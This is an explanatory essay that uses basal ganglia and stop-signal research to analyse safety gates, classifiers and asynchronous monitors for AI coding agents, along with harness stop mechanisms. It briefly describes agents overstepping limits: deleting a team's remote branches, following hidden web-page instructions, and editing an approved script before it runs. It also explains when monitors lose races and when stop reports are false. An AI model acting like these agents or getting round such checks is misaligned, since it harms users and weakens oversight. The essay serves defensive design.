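output = 0.2 + 0.5 × (sum of all saliences) − own salience

The 0.2 is the steady firing that holds every action back. The middle term is the broad excitation from the STN, and the last is the focused inhibition from the striatum. Suppose the selector releases an action when its output falls below 0.2, and three actions have saliences of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The saliences sum to 1.1, so each channel starts from 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75.

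| Salience | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15 | Released |
| 0.4 | 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 | Held back |
| 0.1 | 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 | Held back |

The formula also has a flaw that the full model has to correct. If a fourth action is added with a salience of 0.3, the sum rises to 1.4 and the leading action's output rises to 0.30. The selector then releases nothing, although the leading action is as urgent as before and still well ahead.

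In the full model, the external pallidum limits this effect. The STN excites it and it inhibits the STN, which keeps the broad excitation from growing out of control as more actions compete. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998), in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*, tested an early version with and without that inhibition. They introduced three actions in turn, with saliences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The intact model released the first, ignored the second, and switched to the third when it arrived. Without the inhibition, the arrival of the weaker second action raised the output that held back the first, and the model no longer released the winning actions properly.

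### A robot with hunger and fear

A model that picks the largest of several numbers might still fail in a body with noisy sensors and more than one need. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, therefore used an extended version to control a wheeled robot six centimetres across. A hungry rat in an unfamiliar box at first keeps to the walls and later carries food to a corner, and they based the robot's task on this behaviour. Small cylinders served as food, and lamps marked the nest corners. The robot could look for a cylinder, pick one up, look for a wall, follow a wall, or put a cylinder down.

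At each step, the program worked out a salience for each of these behaviours from the robot's sensors and from two simulated drives, hunger (H) and fear (F). When the robot is in the open with an empty gripper and nothing nearby, the published formulas reduce to:

look for a cylinder = 0.24 − 0.06F + 0.45H

look for a wall = 0.23 + 0.18F

At the start of a trial, fear is high and hunger is low, so the robot heads for a wall. But once hunger (H) passes about 0.51, looking for food becomes the more salient behaviour, even at full fear (F = 1).

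Over five trials of five minutes each, 84.4% of the contests ended with one behaviour fully released and all the others held back. Another 9.7% ended with a partial release, and in 5.9% the robot did nothing. On 10.1% of the steps, the robot continued a behaviour even though another had a higher salience, and this persistence prevents dithering. The robot generally found cylinders, picked them up and took them to a nest.

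Prescott and colleagues then added 0.4 to every salience. This did not change the ranking, so a rule that always picked the highest number would have behaved as before. In five trials, the robot never completed a foraging sequence. It drove up to a cylinder, backed away to make room for its arm, then went back to searching and pushed the cylinder along the floor. Backing away took the cylinder out of sensor range, which made searching more salient. Normally a built-in boost kept the pickup going through this stage. With all the saliences so high, the model briefly released both behaviours, which weakened the feedback that should have sustained the pickup.

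The experiment shows that a circuit wired like the basal ganglia can select actions well enough to control a robot's simple behavior. It's weaker evidence about how real brains select actions, because Prescott and colleagues adjusted the salience weights by hand until the robot behaved sensibly, and the robot learned nothing.

### Three controls on a mouse's choice

Li and Jin's two-lever task let researchers watch a mouse's selection in progress. The levers were out of reach during the wait. A trained mouse stood near the left lever, which was correct for short waits, then crossed over at about four seconds and stayed near the right lever, which was correct for long waits.

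Of the output cells that changed their firing during the long wait, 48% fired progressively less and 27% fired progressively more. The difference in firing between the two groups closely matched the choices the mice made when the levers came back after intermediate waits. The cells could have been tracking time instead of choice, so Li and Jin reversed the rule, making left correct after eight seconds. The two firing patterns also reversed, which is good evidence that they followed the choice.

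As expected, exciting the direct pathway's striatal cells with light improved the mice's choices on the long trials, and inhibiting them made the choices worse. The indirect pathway was still puzzling, because briefly inhibiting it helped performance while destroying it impaired performance.

Li and Jin propose a "triple-control" model, in which the direct pathway supports the favoured action and the indirect pathway contains two opposed circuits. One suppresses rival actions, and the other holds back the favoured action itself. The circuit that suppresses rivals normally inhibits the other, through connections that weaken when they are very active. Removing the whole indirect pathway lets rival actions interfere, so the mouse chooses badly. Briefly reducing the pathway's activity mostly weakens the hold on the favoured action, so the mouse chooses better. Extra stimulation strengthens that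 hold, and the mouse chooses worse.

Li and Jin built the model to fit these results, so its success in reproducing them is only weak evidence for it. They also tested one further prediction, that the effect of stimulating the indirect pathway depends on how active the pathway already is. In mice, the effect on the output cells did differ between one second and seven seconds into the wait, and there was no such difference for the direct pathway. But the division of the indirect pathway into two parts is still an inference, and Li and Jin allow that the interaction may take place outside the striatum.

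The only thing at stake in this task was a drop of sugar water, and the task never offered a choice between a well-rewarded action and a harmful one. It therefore doesn't show that a circuit that holds back the favoured action can act as a safety check, even a rudimentary one.

### Waiting longer when the options conflict

A selector that always acted at once would make many mistakes when two actions were close. Psychologists describe the alternative with a model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with some random noise, until it reaches a threshold. In the simplest version there are two options, and the process starts midway between them. If a is the distance to either threshold, v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct option, and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

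share of errors = 1 / (1 + e^(2va))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

With v = 1 and a = 1, the error rate is 12% and a decision takes 0.76 units of time. Doubling the threshold, a, cuts the error rate to 2% and raises the decision time to 1.93 units, about two and a half times as long.

*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that the STN helps to raise this threshold when the options conflict. In Michael Frank's circuit model, when the cortex supports several responses at once, it drives the STN harder. The STN then briefly holds back all of the responses while more evidence comes in.

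The evidence in humans comes from people with Parkinson's disease, because surgeons treat some of them by implanting electrodes in the STN. The electrodes can record the STN's activity and deliver rapid stimulation that disrupts its normal function. If the STN delays a choice when actions conflict, stimulation should increase mistakes, especially fast ones.

Three research groups tested this with the Simon task, in which patients choose which hand to use based on a cue's colour, while its position on the screen may favour the other hand. In two of the studies, stimulation increased errors on the fastest conflict trials but not on the slower ones. The third, with fewer patients, found a similar effect that was not statistically significant.

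Patients generally move and feel better with the stimulation on, which complicates any comparison with periods when it is off. A later experiment avoided this problem by giving stimulation in short bursts. The patients judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting, and without stimulation they raised their thresholds on the harder trials. Only bursts between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared eliminated this extra caution. A general change in how the patients felt can't easily explain an effect limited to such a brief window, so there is strong evidence that the STN causes the delay, at least in people with this disease.

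The threshold probably doesn't stay high. Yu, Verstynen and Rubin, in *How the dynamic interplay of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways shapes the time course*, simulated 300 versions of the circuit choosing between left and right. The activity went through a period of deliberation, then one of commitment. The threshold dropped early in fast decisions and later in slow ones. These are simulations, but the idea makes sense for an animal, which could lose food to a rival if it deliberated too long.

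### Learning what to release and what to withhold

Much of an action's salience comes from experience. When an outcome is better than expected, dopamine cells fire a burst, which strengthens the connections from the cortex to the direct-pathway cells that were active at the time. Dopamine dips when an outcome is worse than expected, which strengthens connections to the indirect pathway and makes withholding the action more likely.

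Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly tested this account in 2004 on people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine cells. The patients learned by trial and error which of two symbols was more often correct. They were better at learning to avoid the bad symbols when off their medication, and to choose the good ones when on it. This may be because the drugs raise dopamine enough to fill in the dips, so patients learn less from bad outcomes.

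Dopamine also has an immediate effect, apart from its role in learning. More dopamine shifts the balance further towards release. Prescott and colleagues model this effect in the robot by multiplying the input to the direct pathway by 1 + λ and the input to the indirect pathway by 1 − λ, where λ is the dopamine level. At their usual setting of 0.2, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8.

According to Herz and colleagues, up to about 25% of medicated patients develop impulse-control disorders such as pathological gambling and compulsive shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, carry a particularly high risk. In a large 2010 survey, Weintraub and colleagues found these disorders in 17.1% of patients taking agonists and 6.9% of those not taking them.

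Such disorders mostly improve after surgery for STN stimulation, probably because patients can then take less medication, even though the stimulation makes people decide hastily. Herz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two faults. Stimulation shortens deliberation, so a patient may jump up from a chair without thinking about their poor balance. The drugs change how strongly patients weigh benefits against drawbacks, which can keep someone gambling however long they think about it.

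### Why the winner may still be dangerous

A selector compares actions and releases the one with the most support. Vetting means deciding whether a single action may go ahead at all. Gurney and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that the basal ganglia seem to hold a "veto" over systems' access to the muscles. The brake blocks every action at first, but the circuit lifts it for whichever action wins. If betting the rent money has the highest salience, a selector that is working correctly releases the bet.

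The simplified formula shows the difference most clearly when there is only one candidate. With a single action of salience s, the output is 0.2 + 0.5s − s, or 0.2 − 0.5s. This is below the release threshold of 0.2 for any salience above zero, so an action without a rival always goes ahead. Real circuits and the full model do hold back a very weak request, but they do so because it is weak. A coding agent often proposes one tool call at a time, so a gate that could only rank would have nothing to compare it with.

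Harm could simply lower an action's salience. Brains do something like this, through fear and through learning to withhold, and it prevents many bad actions. But a large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty that is just one term in a sum, as the robot's hunger outweighs even full fear. Bhattarai and Vu's command gate works differently, because its policy can forbid an email containing a confidential key however useful sending it would be. Learning to withhold also requires at least one bad outcome, which may be acceptable for a burnt finger but is a poor way to learn that an agent shouldn't delete a company's only database.

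The distinction matters for how builders train an action classifier. Suppose the agent and the classifier have both learned to predict the same reward, which is how pleased the user is when the task ends. A user asks the agent to clean up old branches, and the agent could do three things.

| Action | Predicted reward |
|---|---|
| Ask which branches the user means | 0.5 |
| Delete the old local branches | 0.7 |
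| Delete the old remote branches | 0.9 |

The remote deletion scores highest because the project looks tidiest afterwards, and the colleague who lost work doesn't complain until the following week. The agent proposes it, and a classifier that allows anything scoring above 0.6 lets it through. If the builders raise the threshold to 0.8, the classifier will block the safer options, the local deletion and even the question, but still allow the remote deletion.

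Real classifiers wouldn't agree with the agent so exactly. Two models trained separately on the same reward make some different mistakes, so the classifier can catch errors that only the agent makes. But it can't catch a fault in the reward itself, because both models have learned it. The agent makes this worse by proposing whatever it scores highest, so actions that the reward overrates will be overrepresented among the calls the classifier checks.

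The remedy is to judge calls by criteria such as whether the user authorised the action and whether anyone can undo it, rather than by the agent's success. Anthropic gave reasons of this kind for blocking the branch deletion. To check how much the difference matters, a builder could train one classifier on task reward and another on authorisation labels, set both to block the same share of harmless calls, and compare how many dangerous calls each lets through. The test should use calls that an agent actually proposed, because a random sample would miss the effect of the agent's own selection.

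### Should an agent slow down under conflict?

Slowing down is more promising to borrow, because agents and brains both face choices in which a little more evidence would change the answer. The equations for errors and decision time also show when slowing down fails. If no useful evidence arrives, v is zero and half the decisions are wrong at any threshold. If the evidence points the wrong way, a higher threshold increases errors, and with v = −1, doubling it raises the error rate from 88% to 98%.

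The brain gets more evidence just by waiting, because the eyes keep sending signals and the cortex keeps processing them. Holding an agent's tool call in a queue for ten seconds adds no evidence, so conflict between possible actions has to trigger a search for particular information. For instance, the agent could check whether anyone has worked on the branches lately, or ask the user.

The builder also needs a way to measure conflict. One option is to run the model several times on the same request and see whether it proposes the same call. If it proposes deleting local branches in half the runs and remote ones in the other half, the request is ambiguous, and asking the user is worth the interruption. If it picks the remote branches every time, the rule to slow down under conflict won't apply. Nor will it apply when the model follows a hidden instruction on a web page in every run. Slowing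 down under conflict could reduce one class of mistakes, but it can't replace a check that also examines calls that show no conflict.

A builder should also leave out the falling threshold. In software, it would be a timeout that approves the action when nobody has answered. An animal that never commits to an action may starve, but branches can usually wait until the morning. If nobody answers in time about a deletion that can't be undone, the system should refuse it.

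## The race between acting and stopping

A queued deletion waits until somebody answers, but once the brain has released a movement, stopping it requires a second command to reach the muscles before the first takes effect. *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2021) gives the example of holding back the reflex to grab a hot pan as it falls. Success depends largely on timing, which psychologists describe with a simple mathematical model. Most of that model also applies to a monitor that watches an AI agent's commands as they run.

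### Timing something that leaves no trace

In the usual version of the stop-signal task, an arrow appears on a screen and the participant presses the matching left or right key as fast as possible. On a minority of trials, often a quarter, the arrow is followed by a stop signal, such as a tone or a change of colour, which means the participant should not press. The time between the arrow and the stop signal is the stop-signal delay, or SSD. Stopping is easy when the delay is short but hard when it is long, because the finger is already moving by the time the signal appears.

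Most experimenters let a computer adjust the delay. Each successful stop lengthens it by 50 milliseconds and each failure shortens it by 50, so participants end up stopping about half the time. Participants can spoil the task by waiting to see whether a stop signal comes, so experimenters tell them not to.

Researchers can time a key press by recording when the key goes down, but they can't directly measure how long stopping takes because a successful stop produces no response to record.

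Gordon Logan and William Cowan found a way round this in 1984 by treating each stop trial as a race. A go process starts when the arrow appears, and a stop process starts when the stop signal appears. If the go process finishes first, the participant presses the key. If the stop process finishes first, there is no press. The time the stop process takes is the stop-signal reaction time, or SSRT. Measured from the arrow, the stop process finishes at SSD + SSRT, so

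chance of pressing despite the signal = share of go times shorter than SSD + SSRT

Suppose a person's go times are normally distributed, with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and that SSRT is always 220 ms. (Real go times have a longer tail on the slow side, and real stopping times vary, but the reasoning is the same.) With a delay of 200 ms, the stop process finishes at 420 ms. That is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean go time, so 21% of go times are shorter.

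| SSD | Stop process finishes at | Presses that escape | Average time of those presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 420 ms | 21% | 363 ms |
| 280 ms | 500 ms | 50% | 420 ms |
| 300 ms | 520 ms | 58% | 433 ms |

The last column contains a testable prediction. Only quick presses occur before the stop takes effect, so presses on failed stops should be faster on average than ordinary presses, and fastest when the delay is short.

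Researchers estimate SSRT from real data by running the formula backwards, which they call the integration method. Suppose a participant pressed on 50% of the stop trials and completed 400 go trials. The researcher ranks the 400 go times from fastest to slowest and takes the 200th, which is 50% of the way along. If that time is 500 ms and the average delay was 280 ms, SSRT is 500 − 280 = 220 ms.

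In *Proactively Adjusting Stopping*, Doekemeijer, Dewulf and colleagues (2023) used a version of this method that counts a go trial without a press as a very slow press of 1,250 ms. Leaving those trials out would shift the ranking. The study's average SSRTs ranged from 224 to 243 ms.

A slower movement allows an estimate of stopping time that doesn't depend on the race model. Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025), in *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, had people slide a computer mouse about 10 cm towards a target, using the whole arm. When a stop signal arrived after the arm had begun to move, the cursor's motion showed that the arm stopped gaining speed an average of 272 ms after the signal. The integration method gave 264 ms for the same people, and those who were slower on one measure tended to be slower on the other.

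### Two kinds of independence

The race model makes two assumptions that sound alike. Context independence means that the stop signal doesn't change how long the go process takes:

P(go time < t | stop signal) = P(go time < t | no stop signal)

The integration method depends on this assumption. Go times can't be observed on successful stop trials, so the method uses go times from trials without a stop signal.

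Stochastic independence means that, on any single trial, a slow go process makes a slow stop process neither more nor less likely. The probability that both processes finish by given times is therefore the product of their separate probabilities.

In *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested whether the stop signal affects the go process, using 14 datasets covering 675 people and 25 versions of the task. They compared the reaction time on each failed stop with that of the ordinary press just before it, because slow drifts in attention or effort should affect neighbouring trials alike. Under the race model, the failed stop should be faster, but it was slower on average when the stop signal came less than 200 ms after the go signal. Since the two kinds of trial differ only in the stop signal, this suggests that the signal itself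 slows the go process when it closely follows the go signal.

The result may arise because going and stopping draw on the same limited mental capacity, as *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* proposes. Bissett's team found signs of larger violations in tasks where people had to work out whether a signal meant "stop", which fits this explanation. Trigger failures, in which the stop signal never starts the stopping process, don't explain the result, because the go process would then run alone and take its normal time.

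Stops rarely fail at short delays, so each version of the task supplied few useful trials, and only six of the 25 showed a statistically significant violation on their own. But the pooled result was significant. The effect matters in practice because about half of the stop trials in the versions with an adjustable delay fell at 200 ms or less. Leaving out the delays under 200 ms shortened the estimated SSRT in 24 of the 25 versions.

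The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which follows nearly 12,000 young people in the United States, provides a much larger sample. In *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data*, Bissett, Hagen and colleagues (2021) analysed 8,464 of them and found that 524 (6.2%) responded more slowly on average when they failed to stop than when there was no stop signal. This cannot happen under the race model if both of its assumptions hold.

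But the ABCD task was itself flawed because the stop signal replaced the arrow on the screen. Participants saw the arrow for an average of only 228 ms on stop trials, compared with 569 ms on go trials. When the delay was zero, they never saw it and had to guess. On failed stops they pressed the correct key 79% of the time, compared with 90% on go trials. The 524 participants therefore show the effect of accidentally changing the go task, and are poor evidence about stopping in general. The other 94% may also have violations, since a person's average can hide one that occurs only at short delays.

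How much the flaw distorts the SSRTs depends on why the shorter view changes people's responses. In simulations of three possible reasons, the race model's estimates were 75 ms too high, 22 ms too high and 61 ms too low. The task's designers replied that researchers mainly want to compare children with one another, and that an error in the average matters less if the children's ranking stays the same.

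Doekemeijer and colleagues found no violation. They tested 41 and then 46 students online and applied four checks, including one that Bissett's team had devised, the comparison with the preceding trial. They suggest that the results differ because of the go task. Their participants matched an arrow to an arrow key, while the participants in Bissett's data on the same question had to remember which shape went with which key.

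*The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task*, in which participants compared numbers, provides some support for this. Failed stops were 62 ms faster than ordinary presses for the easiest comparisons but only 21 ms faster for the hardest. The kind of response also seems to matter. In *Comparing anticipatory and stop-signal response inhibition*, every participant passed the basic check on the standard task, but only 20% of them passed when they had to time their response to a moment they could predict.

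Failed stops can also be too slow when the stop signal has no effect on the go process. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues, 2023) keeps context independence and drops stochastic independence instead. In an exaggerated example, a person is alert on half the trials and drowsy on the other half, and the stop signal comes after 100 ms.

| | Go time | Stop process finishes at | Result |
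|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 ms | 100 + 200 = 300 ms | Stops |
| Drowsy | 600 ms | 100 + 550 = 650 ms | Presses at 600 ms |

When stopping fails, the response always takes 600 ms, while the average go response takes 500 ms. Responses are slower on these trials because drowsiness slows both the go process and the stop process, and stopping fails only on drowsy trials. The stop signal slows neither process.

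Colonius and colleagues describe such links with copulas, functions that join two separate distributions into a joint one. In one of their examples, the chance that both processes have finished by given times is

F × G × [1 + δ(1 − F)(1 − G)]

where F is the chance that the go process has finished by its given time, G is the same for the stop process, and δ, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the two are linked. If δ is 0, the formula reduces to plain multiplication. At the midpoint of both distributions, F and G are 0.5, so the chance that both are faster than usual is 25% without a link and 31% with δ at its maximum.

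A slow failed stop shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. A stopping time of roughly a quarter of a second still looks reliable, because the arm movements give about the same figure by a different method. Small differences between groups depend more on how well the assumptions were checked. Doekemeijer and colleagues, for example, report that SSRT is only 11 or 12 ms shorter when people expect to stop often.

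### The point of no return

The formula also gives the last moment at which a stop signal can work. The stop process has to finish before the go process, so the signal must come before

go time − SSRT

If a press would land 500 ms after the arrow and the SSRT is 220 ms, the deadline is 280 ms after the arrow. The action may look the same just before and just after the deadline, but after it, the time left is shorter than the time it takes to stop.

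Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues looked for this deadline in movements that people start for themselves, in an experiment that *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes as a duel with a computer. Ten people sat with a foot near a button on the floor and pressed it when they liked. Pressing while a light was green won a point, and pressing after it turned red lost one. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers used brain recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that starts a second or more before such a movement. Scientists still dispute what this change means. The program then turned the light red whenever it detected a press coming, and the share of trials in which people pressed while the light was green fell from about two thirds to one third.

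Electrodes on the calf recorded when the leg muscle became active. When the light turned red more than about 200 ms before that moment, people almost never moved. When it turned red later, they couldn't help starting, though they sometimes stopped the foot before it reached the button. (The researchers call this a veto. In the terms used here it is cancellation, because the signal came from outside.)

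Some of the trials on which the light turned red and nobody moved were probably false alarms, where nobody had been about to move, but two findings make it hard to believe that all of them were. First, on 40% of the trials the program recorded its prediction but left the light green, and many of these predictions came more than 200 ms before a real movement. This showed that the program could predict movements that early, yet when the light did turn red that early, most of the movements that should have followed didn't happen. Second, the researchers found a separate EEG sign of preparation on the trials with a red light and no movement, but not on trials from the first stage, when the light turned red at random.

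Why Evolution Is True's *New paper on "free won't" and its relevance to "free will"* (2016), a blog post on the experiment, explains the 200 ms as roughly the time it takes to see a red light and get a signal to the leg. This seems right, because the figure is close to ordinary SSRTs and Schultze-Kraft and colleagues compare the duel to a race between an internal go signal and an external stop signal. On this reading, no special stage in the brain makes an action irrevocable, and a faster stopping process could cancel an action later.

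Other experiments put the point of no return elsewhere. *Probing for Intentions* cites Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate of about 130 ms before the action. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, participants sometimes began to change the force of their fingers on a sensor and still held back the movement, as long as the change stayed below a certain level. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the start of an action. The point also shifts from trial to trial, and the Berlin team warn that it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether it has passed.

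In the mouse movements studied by Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues, how often people succeeded in stopping depends on what counts as a failure. The cursor left its starting square on about half of the stop trials, which a standard analysis would count as a failure to stop. But people interrupted the movement before it reached the target on about 96% of stop trials. The arm took roughly 400 ms to get from the square to the target, and stopping took about 270 ms, so even a signal that arrived as the arm set off usually left enough time. If the harm lay in touching the target, as with a hot pan, stopping after the cursor had left the square would nearly always have prevented it.

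### A command and its monitor

An asynchronous monitor is in the same kind of race with the command it watches. The formula also applies here because it involves only two durations and doesn't depend on neurons.

Suppose the commands an agent runs last 4 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are very long. Suppose the monitor needs 1.5 seconds to recognise a dangerous command and the harness needs another half second to kill it, so that a halt takes 2 seconds from the start. Then

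share that finish before the halt = 1 − e^(−2/4) = 39%

A faster monitor helps less than one might hope.

| Time to halt | Dangerous commands that finish first |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 63% |
| 2 s | 39% |
| 1 s | 22% |
| 0.5 s | 12% |
| 0.04 s | 1% |

People rarely press a key in the first 200 ms, which gives a stop process a head start. But some commands finish almost immediately, so to catch 99% of them the monitor would have to finish its work within 40 ms, which is very little time for a language model to read and judge a command.

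These figures assume that the monitor detects every dangerous command. If it misses 10% of them, then with a 2-second halt, 45% do their full damage (the missed 10% plus 39% of the remaining 90%). The same classifier used as a synchronous gate would let through only the 10% it misses, because each command has to wait for the classifier's decision before it runs.

The independence assumptions matter here too, because dangerous commands often don't take as long as the rest. A builder who works out the odds from how long commands usually take is assuming that they do. A harmless test suite can run for minutes, while a command that drops a database table may need a fraction of a second. If the dangerous commands average half a second, 98% of them finish within the 2 seconds, even though the average over all commands is still 4.

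A heavily loaded computer is like the drowsy participant. If the monitor runs on the same computer as the command, the load slows both, and timing each separately will give the wrong odds of stopping the command. Timing the whole race solves both problems. This means running dangerous commands in a sandbox with dummy data, under realistic load, and counting how often the halt wins.

A synchronous gate adds delay. If each check takes 1.5 seconds and the agent makes 200 tool calls, the user waits an extra five minutes. Most of those calls probably only read files, though. If the gate holds just the 20 that change something outside the sandbox, the wait is 30 seconds. For most agents, that seems a reasonable delay to accept in exchange for removing the race between acting and stopping on those 20 calls.

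Some harnesses already divide calls this way for a different reason. According to Joshi, harnesses commonly start read-only calls while the model is still writing its reply, because waiting would add seconds to every read. Calls that write something or need approval have to wait until the reply is complete. The Berlin team reached the same rule from the duel. A device that acted on a person's readiness potential would be faster than the person, but it would take away the time they might use to reconsider, so the team advise against triggering critical actions this way.

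Holding a call for approval removes the race only if the action that runs is the one the gate checked. An agent could get approval to run a script and then edit the script before it starts, so the gate should approve the exact contents and block the call if they have changed.

### When "stopped" isn't true

In the laboratory, researchers can easily tell whether a stop worked by checking whether the participant pressed the key. This is harder with software, because a harness can report that it has stopped an action while the action continues.

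Joshi found this in a harness he had built. He started a 30-second command and pressed Ctrl-C to interrupt it after 4 seconds. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end and made the change it was meant to make. This happened in all three attempts. In another run, the harness reported that a command had exceeded its 3-second limit, and that command also finished its work. These tests cover one person's program in one mode, so they don't show how common the fault is. They do show that a builder has to measure stopping time up to when the command's effects end, rather than when the harness reports a stop.

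A stop must also do more than kill the running command. When a user presses Stop, the agent may be waiting to retry a failed request to the model, a question may be open on the user's screen, and other agents it started may be working on parts of the task. Any of these can lead to a new action a moment later. Joshi's requirements for a stop cover all three.

- No tool starts and no request goes to the model after the harness has accepted the stop.
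- The harness withdraws every open approval request.
- Helper agents stop too, and report who stopped them.
- The model later hears only what is true about what happened.
- The program shuts down in an orderly way and reports its status correctly.

The requirement about new tools creates its own race between a stop and the next tool call. If a harness checks for a stop only once per step (one request to the model and the tool calls that follow), a tool can start after the stop arrives but before the next check. Checking before every tool start and every model request prevents this.

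Retries are easy to overlook because they can look like ordinary waiting. Joshi's harness sent 18 requests in six bursts over more than four minutes to a simulated model service that was always overloaded. A user who presses Stop between bursts sees nothing running, but the next burst is already scheduled. One of the known faults Joshi lists is a harness treating the stop as another failure. If that harness retries after failures, it could then carry on despite the stop.

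An approval request that stays on the screen after a stop is more dangerous. For example, an agent asks to delete some branches, and the user presses Stop without answering. Ten minutes later the user clicks "Allow" to clear the screen, and the harness deletes the branches for a task the user has already stopped. If the harness withdraws the request when the user presses Stop, a late click does nothing.

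The model needs an accurate account because it will use it to plan its next steps. If a stop closed an approval request and the harness reports a refusal, the model may conclude that the user objects to the action, when nobody made a decision. If the harness reports that a command never ran when it did, the model may run it again, which could send a second payment or email. When the harness can't tell whether an action ran, as after a crash, Joshi has it record the outcome as unknown and tell the model to check before repeating the action. To leave a record to check, the harness must log each action with side effects before starting it, as databases do.

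These failures can occur even when the model doesn't resist being stopped. Whether an agent accepts a halt or works around it is a separate problem. The failures are also hard to catch in testing, because they depend on what is in progress when the user presses Stop. Joshi recommends pressing Stop at every stage of the agent's work, repeating the trickiest stages thirty times, and ordering events by a running number, since two events can have the same millisecond timestamp.

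Stops are frequent enough to justify this care. In Joshi's logs of one person's use, the person stopped 40 turns and 320 ran to completion.

### Moving the deadline

To prevent an action, a stop signal must come early enough for the stop to take effect before the action finishes. A builder can therefore make stopping faster or make the harmful part of the action happen later. People delay their actions when they expect to be stopped. When Doekemeijer and colleagues raised the share of stop trials from 20% to 50%, participants' ordinary presses slowed from about 430 ms to 500 ms or more, even though the instructions discouraged waiting. This delay was several times larger than the reduction in stopping time.

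The simplest version in software is a fixed hold, like the "undo send" button in an email program. If every command waits d seconds before it starts, a monitor that needs 2 seconds from the time of the request loses the race with probability

1 − e^(−(2 − d)/4)

as long as d is less than 2. A hold of 1 second brings the share of lost races from 39% down to 22%, and a hold of 2 seconds brings it to zero.

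A 2-second hold looks just like a synchronous gate, but it approves commands by default. If the monitor crashes or runs slowly, the hold expires and the command goes ahead, whereas a gate that requires an explicit "allow" keeps the command waiting.

Staging an action works better because it can separate the harmful part from the part that is merely slow. The agent that deleted branches on a team's server did it with one command, but it could have worked in stages.

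1. List the branches that match, with the date of the last change and the name of whoever made it.
2. Move them to an archive on the server, where the team can restore them.
3. Wait a week.
4. Delete them for good, after a person has approved the list.

The agent can finish the first two stages in seconds and go on to other work, so the week-long wait doesn't delay the user. A colleague who needs one of the branches will probably notice that it is gone while it is still easy to restore. An asynchronous monitor is good enough for the early stages, because a monitor that takes 2 seconds, or even an hour, will finish well before the last one. Only the final deletion needs a synchronous gate. Similarly, in the arm movement, leaving the starting square did no harm and there was still time to stop before the target.

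A database transaction works similarly. It groups changes that other users don't see until the program commits them. Until then, the program can cancel the whole group and leave the data as it was. A builder can let the agent prepare its changes freely and put the gate at the commit. This also avoids leaving changes partly made. If a monitor kills an ordinary command after it has updated half the customer records, the result may be worse than if the command had finished or never started.

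Staging works only if the agent can't carry out the last stage itself. A mistaken agent that can both fill and empty the archive may do both in the same minute, perhaps to free disk space. The permission to empty the archive should belong to a separate account that the agent can't use. Someone should also try restoring a branch now and then, because an archive that nobody can restore from gives no protection.

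Even a working undo doesn't reverse effects beyond what it restores. If another program detected that a branch was missing and took a website offline, restoring the branch wouldn't undo the hour of downtime. The longer an archived or half-finished state lasts, the more other people and programs may come to depend on it.

Some actions can't be made reversible. If an agent sends a login key to a stranger, the stranger still has the key after the message is deleted from the outbox. The owner can replace the key to limit later damage, but the stranger may have used it within seconds. The point of no return for such an action is the moment the data leave the machine, so the check has to come before then.

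## Noticing that a stop is needed

The race model assumes that every stop signal starts a stop process. Sometimes a signal doesn't start one, and then it makes no difference how fast the person could have stopped. Much the same happens when a harness asks a user to approve a command and the user clicks "Allow" without taking in what the command does.

To stop successfully, a person must both notice the stop signal and hold back the movement. Neuroscientists disagree about which of these the frontal cortex does.

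### A stop command from the frontal cortex

The argument centres on the right inferior frontal gyrus, a fold of cortex low on the right side of the frontal lobe, and the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), near the midline at the top of the lobe, just in front of areas that control movement. On the best-known account, these areas send a stop command to the subthalamic nucleus (STN), which stops the movement by exciting the output nuclei of the basal ganglia.

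Aron and Poldrack supported this account with brain scans in *Cortical and subcortical contributions to Stop signal response inhibition* (2006). When people stopped, the right inferior frontal cortex and the subthalamic nucleus (STN) became more active, and the increase was larger in people who stopped quickly. Aron had also found that people with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus have a longer stop-signal reaction time (SSRT).

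If the frontal cortex triggers stopping, it has to respond before the muscle relaxes. Jana, Hannah and Muralidharan checked this order in *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* by recording brain waves and muscle activity in a series of small experiments.

| Time after the stop signal | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 120 ms | Beta waves (roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second) increase over the right frontal cortex |
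| About 140 ms | The motor system becomes less excitable, even for muscles the task doesn't use |
| About 160 ms | Activity in the responding finger muscle starts to fall |
| About 220 ms | The stop is complete, as estimated by SSRT |

The muscle figure comes from trials in which the finger began to tense but didn't press the key. In the first experiment, with ten people, this happened on about half of the successful stops. SSRT is longer partly because a key press lags behind the muscle activity that causes it.

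The order of events is consistent with a stop command. But an area that only detected the signal would also have to respond early, so we can't tell from timing what the frontal activity is for.

### Stopping or noticing

On a stop trial, people see or hear a rare, important signal and also stop. Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010), in *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, separated the two by keeping the signal the same and changing what people did when it appeared. Fourteen people watched left and right arrows, about a quarter of which were followed by an up arrow. In one block they silently counted the up arrows, in another they pressed a button when one appeared, and in the last they withheld a press.

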